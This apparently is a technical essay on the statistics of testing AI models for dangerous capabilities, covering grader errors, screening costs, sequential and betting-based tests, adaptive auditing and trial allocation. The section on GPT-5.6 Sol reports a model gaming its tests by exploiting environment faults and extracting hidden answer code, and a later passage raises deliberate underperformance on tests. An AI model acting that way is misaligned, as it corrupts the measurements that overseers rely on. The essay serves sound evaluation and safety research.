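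Angelopoulos and colleagues tried both policies on Chatbot Arena, a collection of head-to-head comparisons between chatbots, to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The weak grader was a small fine-tuned model, and the strong grader was the majority of ten verdicts from a larger model. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the input-dependent policy needed about 40% of the budget that strong grading alone required. The two policies differed little when the weak grader was about equally unsure of every comparison, and also on a question-answering task with human grades.

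Those figures come from a case in which the researchers already knew from comparisons between other chatbots how accurate the weak grader was. When they lacked such data, they had the strong grader score the first 200 outputs to find out, and the gains were smaller.

### When successes are rare

Unlike the Chatbot Arena estimate, which concerned a common event, a claim that a model lacks a capability concerns a rare one. In an example from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), comparing the rare-failure rates of two models took a few hundred thousand labelled runs. A weak grader would be most valuable in such cases, but the fixed-rate rule hardly uses one.

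Suppose a model succeeds in 0.1% of trials, and a yes-or-no weak grader catches 80% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. V is then about 0.001 and D is about 0.05, fifty times larger, so the rule sends every output to the specialist. A grader that never flagged anything would have a smaller D, because it would be wrong only once in 1,000 outputs.

Part of the problem is that a flag counts as a score of 1, although only 1.6% of flagged outputs are successes. The evaluator can calibrate the scores by giving each flagged output 0.016 and each unflagged output 0.0002. This lowers D to just under 99% of V. At the costs used above, with generation at 1, the rule still sends every output to the expensive grader. If outputs cost nothing to generate, it would send 41%, so an evaluator who left out the generation cost would send far too few.

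A calibrated score with more than two levels helps only slightly. Suppose the grader gives a high score to half of the successes and only 0.5% of the failures, and a middling score to the other outputs it flagged before. The rule then sends 67% of outputs to the specialist but saves only 0.3%.

The input-dependent policy does much better because the evaluator sends the specialist every flagged output but only 14% of the unflagged ones, about 18% of the total. For the same precision, this costs 55% less than having the specialist grade everything. Calibration doesn't affect this result, since the specialist's verdict replaces every flag.

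The estimate can still vary a lot. Of 10,000 outputs, about ten would be successes, and the weak grader would miss two. About three-quarters of the time, the specialist would see neither. If the specialist saw one, it would count as seven successes and raise the estimate from 0.08% to 0.15%.

An evaluator also has to know the rates before setting the policy. With a success rate of 0.1%, a trial batch of 200 outputs would contain no successes 82% of the time, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing from it about how many successes the weak grader misses.

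Evaluators can also leave most flags unchecked and correct the overall flag rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a failure rate from a small set of expert labels and a large set of labels from a model, allowing for the model's errors. The simplest such correction subtracts the false-flag rate from the share of outputs flagged, then divides by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. In the example, the weak grader flags 5.075% of outputs, so the estimate is (0.05075 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05), or 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

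But if the evaluator assumed a false-flag rate of 4.9% instead of 5%, the estimate would more than double, to 0.23%. At 5.1%, it would be negative. Measuring the false-flag rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 180,000 expert-graded failures. Having a specialist look at the flagged outputs is far cheaper.

### Screening for a clean record

To claim that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator needs evidence from failed trials, not a precise success rate. The evaluator can get that evidence by sending only flagged outputs to the specialist and counting a trial as a success only if the specialist confirms it.

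This example uses the same costs and error rates as before, and assumes that a capable model succeeds in 5% of trials (q1 = 0.05) and that the specialist makes no mistakes. If the specialist grades everything, a trial costs 51 units and a failure provides 0.074 bits of evidence. With screening, a trial on a model that lacks the capability costs 1 + 0.1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.6 units. The sensitivity falls to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so a failure provides 0.059 bits. Screening therefore gives about 11 times as much evidence per unit of cost.

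If the prices are swapped, so that generation costs 50 units and specialist grading costs 1, grading everything still costs 51 units a trial, but screening now costs 50.15. Screening then saves the evaluator less than 2% of the cost and loses a fifth of the evidence.

| | Specialist grades everything, either way round | Screening when grading costs 50 | Screening when generation costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
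| Cost of one trial | 51 | 3.6 | 50.15 |
| Evidence from one failed trial | 0.074 bits | 0.059 bits | 0.059 bits |
| Evidence per 1,000 units | 1.5 bits | 16.4 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Failed trials needed to divide the odds by 100 | 90 | 113 | 113 |
| Total cost | 4,590 | 407 | 5,667 |

A short rule covers both cases. Let a be the share of successes that the weak grader catches and b the share of failures that it wrongly flags. When q1 is small, screening preserves roughly a fraction a of the evidence, so it is the better choice if a(g + r_s) is greater than g + r_w + b·r_s. Rearranged, this is

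(a − b)·r_s > (1 − a)·g + r_w.

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, screening lowers the total cost when specialist grading costs more than about a quarter of what generation costs, plus a small amount to cover the weak grader.

Laboratory protocols easily meet this condition. If weak grading costs five cents per protocol, screening lowers the average cost per protocol from $300 to about $15. A budget of $1 million then covers about 65,000 protocols instead of 3,300. If the specialist confirmed no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about one in 17,000 instead of one in 1,100.

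That bound depends on the catch rate, which is expensive to measure. The evaluator needs outputs known to be successes, and a control model with a sensitivity of 0.05 would need about 400 attempts to produce 20 of them. At 51 units each, those attempts would cost 20,400 units, over four times the price of having the specialist grade the whole test. If the weak grader then caught 16 of the 20, its catch rate could still be from 56% to 94%. Measuring the catch rate is worth the cost only if the evaluator will use the same grader on many models.

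The weak grader can also cause a common-cause miss, for example by overlooking every success that uses an unfamiliar method. If the chance of that is one in ten, screening alone has the same 10-fold limit as before. To get past that limit, the evaluator can also send some unflagged outputs to the specialist. If the evaluator sends 30% of them, 159 trials are enough for a 100-fold reduction and cost about 2,840 units. That is still 38% cheaper than having the specialist grade everything, but it loses most of the 11-fold advantage.

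### How often model graders are wrong

The assumed error rates are plausible for some tasks. *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 study of legal question answering, compared a model's grades for GPT-4o's answers with those of human raters. The grading model accepted 85% of the answers the humans considered correct and 3% of those they considered wrong. The human raters had an official answer to every question, but a specialist judging a new laboratory protocol usually has no answer key.

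*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model grader with three experts on a test of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. The experts scored 50 conversations for how well a model had resisted attempts to extract hazardous information, and 50 replies for how usable their harmful content was. The grader put the items in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for harm, but its scores were higher by an average of 24 points out of 100 for resistance and 18 for harm.

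The grader's overestimates of harm would send too many replies to a specialist, which wastes money but is otherwise safe. Its overestimates of resistance are more serious because they would let it pass conversations in which the model had given in. These overestimates were larger in the conversations that the experts considered more dangerous.

Subtracting a constant from the grader's scores would therefore not correct them. An evaluator would do better to use the scores only to rank outputs, then send the worst-ranked ones to a specialist along with a random sample of the rest. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, also gave replies from GPT models harm scores 7.9 points above the average of five other model graders, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for replies from other model families. Ranking outputs from different developers' models together could thus send too many of one developer's outputs to the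 specialist and too few of another's.

Specialists also differ in how strictly they grade. On harm, the strictest of the three experts gave an average score of 36 and the most lenient gave 46. Calculations that assume the strong grader is never wrong therefore overstate how much its verdicts can prove.

Model graders did much better in *SecRespond* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate computer systems after a break-in. A security expert graded 60 checkpoints using the same marking scheme, without seeing the models' grades. The grades differed by at most one point on 98% of checkpoints, and the models were slightly stricter. The models probably did better here because an investigator's findings are easier to check against a marking scheme than the usefulness of a dangerous protocol. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a grader validated in one field will be as accurate in another.

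### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

Even when software grades the results, someone has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

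| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress.

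When the claim is that a model can't do a task, counting cheating as failure is the least cautious choice. A run in which the model takes a shortcut doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Suppose a model never succeeds honestly in ten runs and cheats in four of them. Counting all ten as failures gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on its success rate, while leaving out the four gives 39%. Even the higher figure could be too low if the model tends to cheat in runs it would otherwise have completed honestly. In a hacking test, breaking out of the test environment may itself demonstrate the capability being tested.

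Someone therefore has to review the runs, which adds a grading cost to tests that otherwise have almost none. The screening calculation can also be used to decide when to review every run. For The Last Ones, the calculation uses a cost of $230 a run, the sensitivity of 0.3 estimated earlier, and an automatic monitor with the same error rates as the weak grader. Under these assumptions, reviewing every run is better as long as a review costs less than about $74, or about half an hour of an expert's time at $150 an hour. If a review takes longer, the expert should read only the runs that the monitor flags and a random sample of the rest.

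## What guarantee remains when cost and earlier results decide what is tested

Evaluators rarely run exactly the trials they planned. They stop when the results look clear, extend a test that the model nearly passed, or switch to a different test because they learned little from the last one. The zero-success bound doesn't account for these changes because it assumes that the evaluator fixed the number and type of trials in advance.

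### Extending a test and stopping it early

To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of trials, an evaluator needs 299 trials if the plan allows no successes. The exact bound requires 473 trials if the plan allows one success and 628 if it allows two.

An evaluator might start with 299 trials, extend the test to 473 if the model succeeds at all, and extend it again to 628 if the model has succeeded more than once by then. Each of these three test lengths, used alone, would wrongly clear a model with a 1% success rate at most 5% of the time. Used in sequence, they clear it 9.3% of the time, because the model gets three chances to pass. Further extensions raise that figure. Zhou and colleagues point out that an analyst who checks an ordinary significance test after every observation is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even when there is no real effect.

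The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that lets the evaluator look after every trial. It is called the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator names a dangerous rate, here 1%, and a safe one, here 0.1%, and keeps a running ratio:

R = (probability of the record at the safe rate) / (probability of the record at the dangerous rate).

Each failure multiplies R by 0.999/0.99, or 1.0091, and each success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The evaluator declares the capability absent if R reaches 20 and present if R falls to 1/20. A model at either rate then has at most a 5% chance of getting the wrong verdict. A model that never succeeds passes after 332 trials. One success adds about 254 trials to that total, and if two successes occur within the first 179 trials, the evaluator declares the capability present.

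### Why a clean record needs 299 trials

An early-stopping rule cannot reduce the number of consecutive failures needed to declare a capability absent. Suppose a rule declares absence after 298 trials without a success. A model with a 1% success rate fails 298 times in a row with probability 0.99^298, or 5.004%, so the rule would clear it more often than the permitted 5%. What the rule does after a success cannot lower that probability.

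A rule that sometimes stops earlier at random can't reduce the average number of trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on that average for every valid evaluator that is sure to reach a verdict when the model never succeeds, including evaluators that choose tests adaptively or at random. For a single task, a 1% rate and a 5% permitted error, the limit is 298.07 trials, the same figure the zero-success formula gives before rounding up.

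In a 2026 workshop paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a one-sided test of whether the true success rate is below a threshold, based on the number of successes in a set of independent trials. They derive exact tests for a fixed number of trials and a version of Wald's sequential test. They say the sequential version gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

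The 40% saving must be measured against plans that allow some successes. At a 1% threshold, cutting 299 trials by 40% would leave about 180, and a model with a 1% success rate fails 180 times in a row 16% of the time. In the example above, holding both error rates to 5% with a fixed number of trials takes 628 trials, with up to two successes allowed. Wald's test takes 332 trials on a model that never succeeds, 47% fewer than the fixed plan, and an average of about 425 on a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time, 32% fewer.

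Evaluators have good reason to tolerate a few successes. By Chang's figures, a model that succeeds in 0.5% of trials, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a success. A plan that allows no successes would usually reject this model, although it meets the standard. A developer might want that strictness for a capability such as taking over a corporate network, but probably not for a claim about how often a model gives harmful answers.

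If the plan requires the model to have no successes, testing can always stop at the first one without weakening any guarantee, because the model has already failed to meet the requirement. This can save a lot on capable models.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluations. They report that several widely cited findings of inability are statistically underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply, meaning the evaluations had too few trials to support those claims even if the claims are true. Kaur similarly found that public prompt lists are too short for harm rates of 0.1%.

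### Betting against a hypothesis

Wald's ratio belongs to a larger family of methods that work like gambling. The evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the model succeeds in at least 1% of trials, at odds that give no profit on average if the hypothesis is true. The evaluator's running wealth is an e-process, which is any quantity that is never negative and that, if the hypothesis is true, averages at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops.

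If the hypothesis is true, the evaluator's wealth has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, an evaluator who stopped on reaching 20 would have more than one unit on average, which the odds don't allow. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence against the hypothesis at 95% confidence, however often the evaluator checked the results. Researchers call such guarantees anytime-valid.

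The evaluator chooses the size of the bet. The table shows three bets that are exactly fair at a success rate of 1%.

| Bet | A failure multiplies wealth by | A success multiplies wealth by | Failures needed if the model never succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on failure | 1.0101 | 0 | 299 |
| Wald's ratio, with a safe rate of 0.1% | 1.0091 | 0.1 | 332 |
| About half as much | 1.005 | 0.505 | 601 |

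The first bet requires the fewest possible trials if there are no successes, but a single success leaves the evaluator with nothing to bet. The third requires twice as many trials, but each success sets the evaluator back only about 137 trials. Evaluators should bet heavily if they expect no successes and less if they expect an occasional one.

Other anytime-valid methods can be far more expensive. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) lets the evaluator stop whenever the observed rate plus a margin falls below the threshold. After n trials the margin is

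√{ln[2 log2(2n)/δ] / (2n)},

where δ is the permitted error. With δ = 5% and no successes, the margin falls to 1% only after about 32,300 trials. The formula is valid but allows for as much random variation as an event that happens half the time, whereas rare successes vary much less. Chang (2026), in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression*, notes that methods based on betting give narrower intervals for outcomes of this kind. An evaluator who chose the wrong formula would pay for a hundred times too many trials.

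Betting also works when the probability being bounded changes during the test. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who fixes each kind of fault that testing reveals. They bound the probability that the next output shows a kind of fault nobody has seen yet, which falls as testing proceeds. They spread the initial money over many possible starting points, so that new faults found early don't ruin the bets that begin later. If testing reveals no faults, their formula brings the bound below 1% after about 470 trials, compared with 299 for the heaviest bet.

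On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, their bound was tighter than one based on the Good–Turing estimator, the classic method for predicting unseen species, even when the Good–Turing bound wasn't corrected for checking the results repeatedly. The approach suits claims about how a repaired system will behave in use, but it works less well for claims that a model lacks a capability, because blocking one way of attacking a network doesn't remove the skill the model used.

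### Letting earlier results choose the next test

If the evaluator also chooses which inputs to test as results come in, it no longer makes sense to estimate the overall success rate, because results from a search for a model's worst inputs are a poor guide to its average. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask about groups of inputs instead. They call a group a failure mode if it makes up at least a stated share of all inputs and the model's average score on it falls below a threshold. For dangerous capabilities, a good score means that the model did not show the capability, so a failure mode is a kind of task at which the model is too capable. "Danger zone" is a clearer name here, since "failure" elsewhere means a trial without a success.

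They test two hypotheses at once:

- The model's hypothesis is that no danger zone exists.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's way of searching will settle on a danger zone within a budget of m trials.

At every trial, the auditor picks a group, draws an input from it at random and bets on the result. If the bets against the hypothesis that the model is safe grow to 20 times their starting stake, the auditor concludes that the model has a danger zone. If the bets against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous reach that level, the model passes the audit. At most one of these hypotheses can be true, so running both tests doesn't raise the chance of a wrong conclusion above 5%.

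An auditor can find danger at any time but can't pass a model before trial m. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before trial m, any valid test is no more likely to pass a sound model than a flawed one that the auditor is about to expose. An auditor who is still learning where to look might find the danger zone on the next trial.

They report reaching conclusions with as few as 20 observations. This is below the 299-trial minimum because the threshold is different. One of their experiments used a threshold of 83%, and a bettor who stakes everything needs only 17 good results in a row to rule out a score below that. For a dangerous capability, the threshold might be 99% of trials without a success, which brings the requirement back to 299 trials. Trials count only from trial m onward, so with a budget of 100, a pass would take at least 398 trials. A finding of danger can still be quick. If the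 auditor bets that a group has a success rate of 30%, a success on the first trial multiplies the auditor's wealth by 30 and ends the test.

#### The experiments

Zhou and colleagues first simulated AI systems answering graduate-level science questions. One system had no weak group, which they call a "danger zone", and the others did badly on chemistry, especially at higher levels of education. The researchers compared auditors who sampled by a plan fixed in advance with adaptive auditors, who retrained a predictive model after every answer and sampled where the model predicted low scores. They ran each simulation 100 times.

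Adaptive auditors found the weak chemistry group much more often than auditors with fixed plans, who often passed the flawed systems. The best adaptive version adjusted its bets to the failure rate it expected, and it spread them over different starting points because it needed time to learn where to look. An auditor told in advance which group was weak could expose it in 15 to 25 observations. On the sound system, every method had a high pass rate, but better auditors needed many more observations because they kept seeking out the groups with the lowest scores.

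The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An auditor who looked only at the average would have found the system above the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor didn't know the categories, but it learned from the wording of the queries to concentrate on the weak ones.

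#### What a pass is worth

The passes for flawed systems were statistically correct, because the auditor rejected only the hypothesis that this particular search would find a danger zone. The search was poor, so that hypothesis was false. For example, an auditor who never tests whether a model can exploit memory errors will pass a model that can exploit only those.

To turn a pass into a claim about the model, the auditor needs a search guaranteed to settle on a danger zone eventually if one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses then become opposites as the budget grows. A search that samples at random while learning to predict the scores can meet this condition, but it may need far more trials than anyone could run. For a finite budget, the auditor could plant danger zones in other models as positive controls and measure how often the search finds them. The share it misses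 would limit how much evidence a pass provides, as with any common-cause miss.

The method also needs each input to be a random draw from the chosen group. An expert's adaptive campaign doesn't meet this condition, so it still counts as one trial. If the expert instead chose the type of attack and let a generator produce the individual tasks, each task could count as a trial. Zhou and colleagues used only automated auditors and left teams of people and AI agents to future work.

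### Claims about several capabilities

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities at once, and whether they need stricter tests as a result depends on what they want to claim. Suppose a developer runs 299 trials for each of ten capabilities and releases the model only if no trial shows a dangerous capability. If the model would show any one of them with a probability of at least 1% per trial, it has less than a 5% chance of passing that capability's test, and therefore less than a 5% chance of being released. The release decision needs no correction for the number of capabilities tested.

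A developer who publishes a separate verdict on each capability needs to correct for the number of capabilities tested. If a model showed each of ten capabilities in exactly 1% of trials, and the tests were independent, running 299 trials per capability would leave a 40% chance of falsely declaring at least one capability absent. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten, the permitted error for each test falls from 5% to 0.5%, which takes 528 clean trials instead of 299, or 5,280 in total instead of 2,990. With a hundred, each capability would need only 757 trials, because the number of trials per capability grows with the logarithm of the number of capabilities.

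The other correction, due to Simes, is less strict when many results are favourable together. It sorts the tests by how strong their evidence is and compares the weakest with the full 5%, so procedures built on it let a tester declare all ten capabilities absent after 299 clean trials each. These procedures assume that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. They also fit less easily with early stopping. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which is about experiments on commercial products, finds that Bonferroni combines with sequential monitoring without further assumptions, because each measure follows its own stopping schedule. It also finds that Hommel's method, which is based on Simes's, does not combine as well.

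Sometimes one trial tests for every skill at once, as in a long agent run where the model could show any of ten skills. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in general, with examples that include animal species and genetic mutations. If an evaluator looks for M things in n trials, then with confidence 1 − α, the highest rate among those that never appeared is at most ln(M/α)/n. For ten skills and α = 0.05, about 530 runs in total bring this bound below 1%.

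Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the skills that never appeared breaks the guarantee, because the evaluator has used the results to choose which skills to count. For example, if the model showed six of the ten skills, the evaluator might correct for the remaining four and do only about 440 runs. Colombi and colleagues offer a valid bound that replaces M with a smaller number estimated from the data. They also prove that no method can improve on the bound's general form, which includes the logarithm of the number of unseen categories.

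### Testing costly inputs less often

When some inputs cost much more than others, an evaluator will want to use fewer of the expensive ones. Suppose a claim covers a set of hacking tasks, where 80% are short and cost $10 an attempt, and 20% are long and cost $230. If the model fails all 3,000 trials run in those proportions, the upper bound on its overall success rate is 0.1%.

Now suppose the evaluator draws long tasks at a tenth of their natural share, so that only 60 of the 3,000 trials are long. If the model fails all 60, its success rate on long tasks could still be as high as 4.9%. Since long tasks make up a fifth of the tasks the claim covers, the overall rate could be 0.97%, nearly ten times the earlier bound. The bias-removing weights used in active testing don't help, because there are no successes to weight.

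Treating the test as a series of bets leads to the same result. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from the mix in use. But if each success on an undersampled task has to count ten times, the evaluator must keep enough money to cover a tenfold loss, and so can bet only about a tenth as much. Ruling out a success rate of 1% then takes about 2,990 trials without a success, instead of 299.

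#### Neyman's allocation

The standard way to divide a sample among groups with different costs goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Let w be a group's share of the claim, c the cost of one trial in it, and S the standard deviation of its results. To estimate the overall average as precisely as possible for a given budget, the number of trials in each group should be proportional to

w × S / √c.

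The evaluator runs more trials in groups that are larger or more variable, and fewer in groups that cost more to test. At the prices above, long tasks cost 23 times as much as short ones, so if S is equal, the evaluator would draw long tasks about a fifth as often as their share implies.

The formula stops working when the model never succeeds. S is √[p(1 − p)] for a group with success rate p, so if a pilot run has no successes, the estimate of S is zero for every group and the formula can't divide the budget. If the pilot has a single success, the formula assigns the entire budget to the group where it occurred. An evaluator can avoid both problems by assuming that S is the same for every group, but the resulting allocation is still designed to make an estimate precise. The evaluator needs a different design to limit how high the overall success rate could be when the model has failed every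 test.

#### Sampling in proportion to share

Suppose the evaluator runs n_h trials in each group h and sees no success. If the success rates p_h are small, the probability of this record is about exp(−Σ n_h·p_h). At 95% confidence, the evaluator can't rule out any set of rates for which

Σ n_h·p_h ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.

The overall rate is Σ w_h·p_h. With no assumption about where successes would appear, the evaluator has to allow for the worst case, in which they all occur in the group with the fewest trials relative to its share. The bound is therefore

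3 × the largest value of w_h/n_h.

To bring this bound down to a target b, every group needs at least 3w_h/b trials. Extra trials in one group do not lower the bound while another group has the largest ratio, so the cheapest plan gives every group exactly 3w_h/b. The evaluator therefore samples each group in proportion to its share, regardless of its cost. No valid method can do better, because any smaller bound would be wrong more than 5% of the time for some set of rates.

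The table compares three ways of spending $16,200 on the hacking tasks, with bounds calculated without the small-rate approximation.

| Plan | Short tasks | Long tasks | 95% bound on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to share | 240 | 60 | 0.99% |
| Neyman's formula with equal S | 746 | 38 | 1.5% |
| Short tasks only | 1,620 | 0 | 20.1% |

Under the proportional plan, the long tasks take 85% of the money. Moving money to the short tasks produces many more trials that the model fails, but a weaker claim. If the evaluator drops the long tasks, the bound cannot fall below 20%, because the model might succeed on all of them.

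There is an exception when a costly group of tasks is so small that the evaluator can assume the model always succeeds on it and still show that the overall success rate is low. Suppose 0.5% of the tasks are long and cost $1,000 each, while the rest cost $1 each. The evaluator can skip the long tasks, count them all as successes, and show with 595 short trials that the overall rate is below 1%. That costs $595, whereas proportional sampling would include one or two long tasks at $1,000 each.

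The result also depends on the stated share of each kind of task, but an attacker can choose the kind at which the model is best. To show that the rate is below 1% for each kind separately, the evaluator needs 299 clean trials of each, which cost $71,760 in total.

### Assumptions that link cheap inputs to costly ones

To save money on the expensive long tasks, the evaluator has to assume something about how the model's success rate on them relates to its rate on short tasks. If the long-task rate is at most k times the short-task rate, the overall rate is at most 0.8 + 0.2k times the short-task rate, and the evaluator can test only short tasks. If long tasks are never easier than short ones, k is 1, and 299 short trials costing $2,990 replace the $16,200 plan. If k is 5, the evaluator needs 538 short trials, which cost $5,380. The saving disappears when k reaches 23, the ratio of the price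 of a long trial to that of a short one.

A k of 1 relies on the assumption that a model that fails the short tasks would also fail the long ones, which are usually harder. This assumption would not hold if a model refused or deliberately underperformed only on the short tasks, so the evidence for it has to include models that fail those tasks.

Test results are more strongly linked to the harm when every route to it passes through the same steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study a method in which evaluators divide a task into milestones and test each one separately, starting the model from a prepared state. The chance of completing the task in one uninterrupted attempt is the product of the chances at each step. If the model fails both trials at each of four milestones, evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence that this chance is below 1%. Reaching the same conclusion by testing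 the whole task would take 299 failed attempts instead of eight short trials.

If the steps cost about the same to test, the evaluator should divide the trials equally among them. If the prices differ greatly, testing only one step may be cheaper. For example, if a trial costs $1 for one step and $230 for each of three others, two trials of every step cost $1,382, while 299 trials of the $1 step cost $299. In such cases the evaluator can choose what to test based on cost, as in the argument from a necessary skill.

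The saving shrinks when an attacker can keep trying, and it shrinks faster the more progress the attacker keeps after a failure. Suppose the attacker can make 1,000 attempts at individual steps. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, 13 clean trials at each of the four milestones are enough to support a 1% limit on the chance of completing the task. If the attacker keeps all progress, as an intruder with a secure foothold in a network might, the evaluator needs about 1,070 at each. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that ten clean trials at each of four milestones support a 1% limit, at 97.5% confidence, for 169 attempts when failure erases all progress, but for only 10 when it erases none.

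These figures assume that the attacker can't skip a milestone and that, whatever has happened earlier in a real attack, the model is never more likely to pass a step than it is from the prepared state. Suppose that in one attack in ten, the attacker has a trick that works at every step, and that nothing works in the other nine. Tests from fresh states would show a 10% success rate at each of two steps. Multiplying those rates gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the real chance is 10%. The milestone tests can't reveal the difference because each covers only one step.
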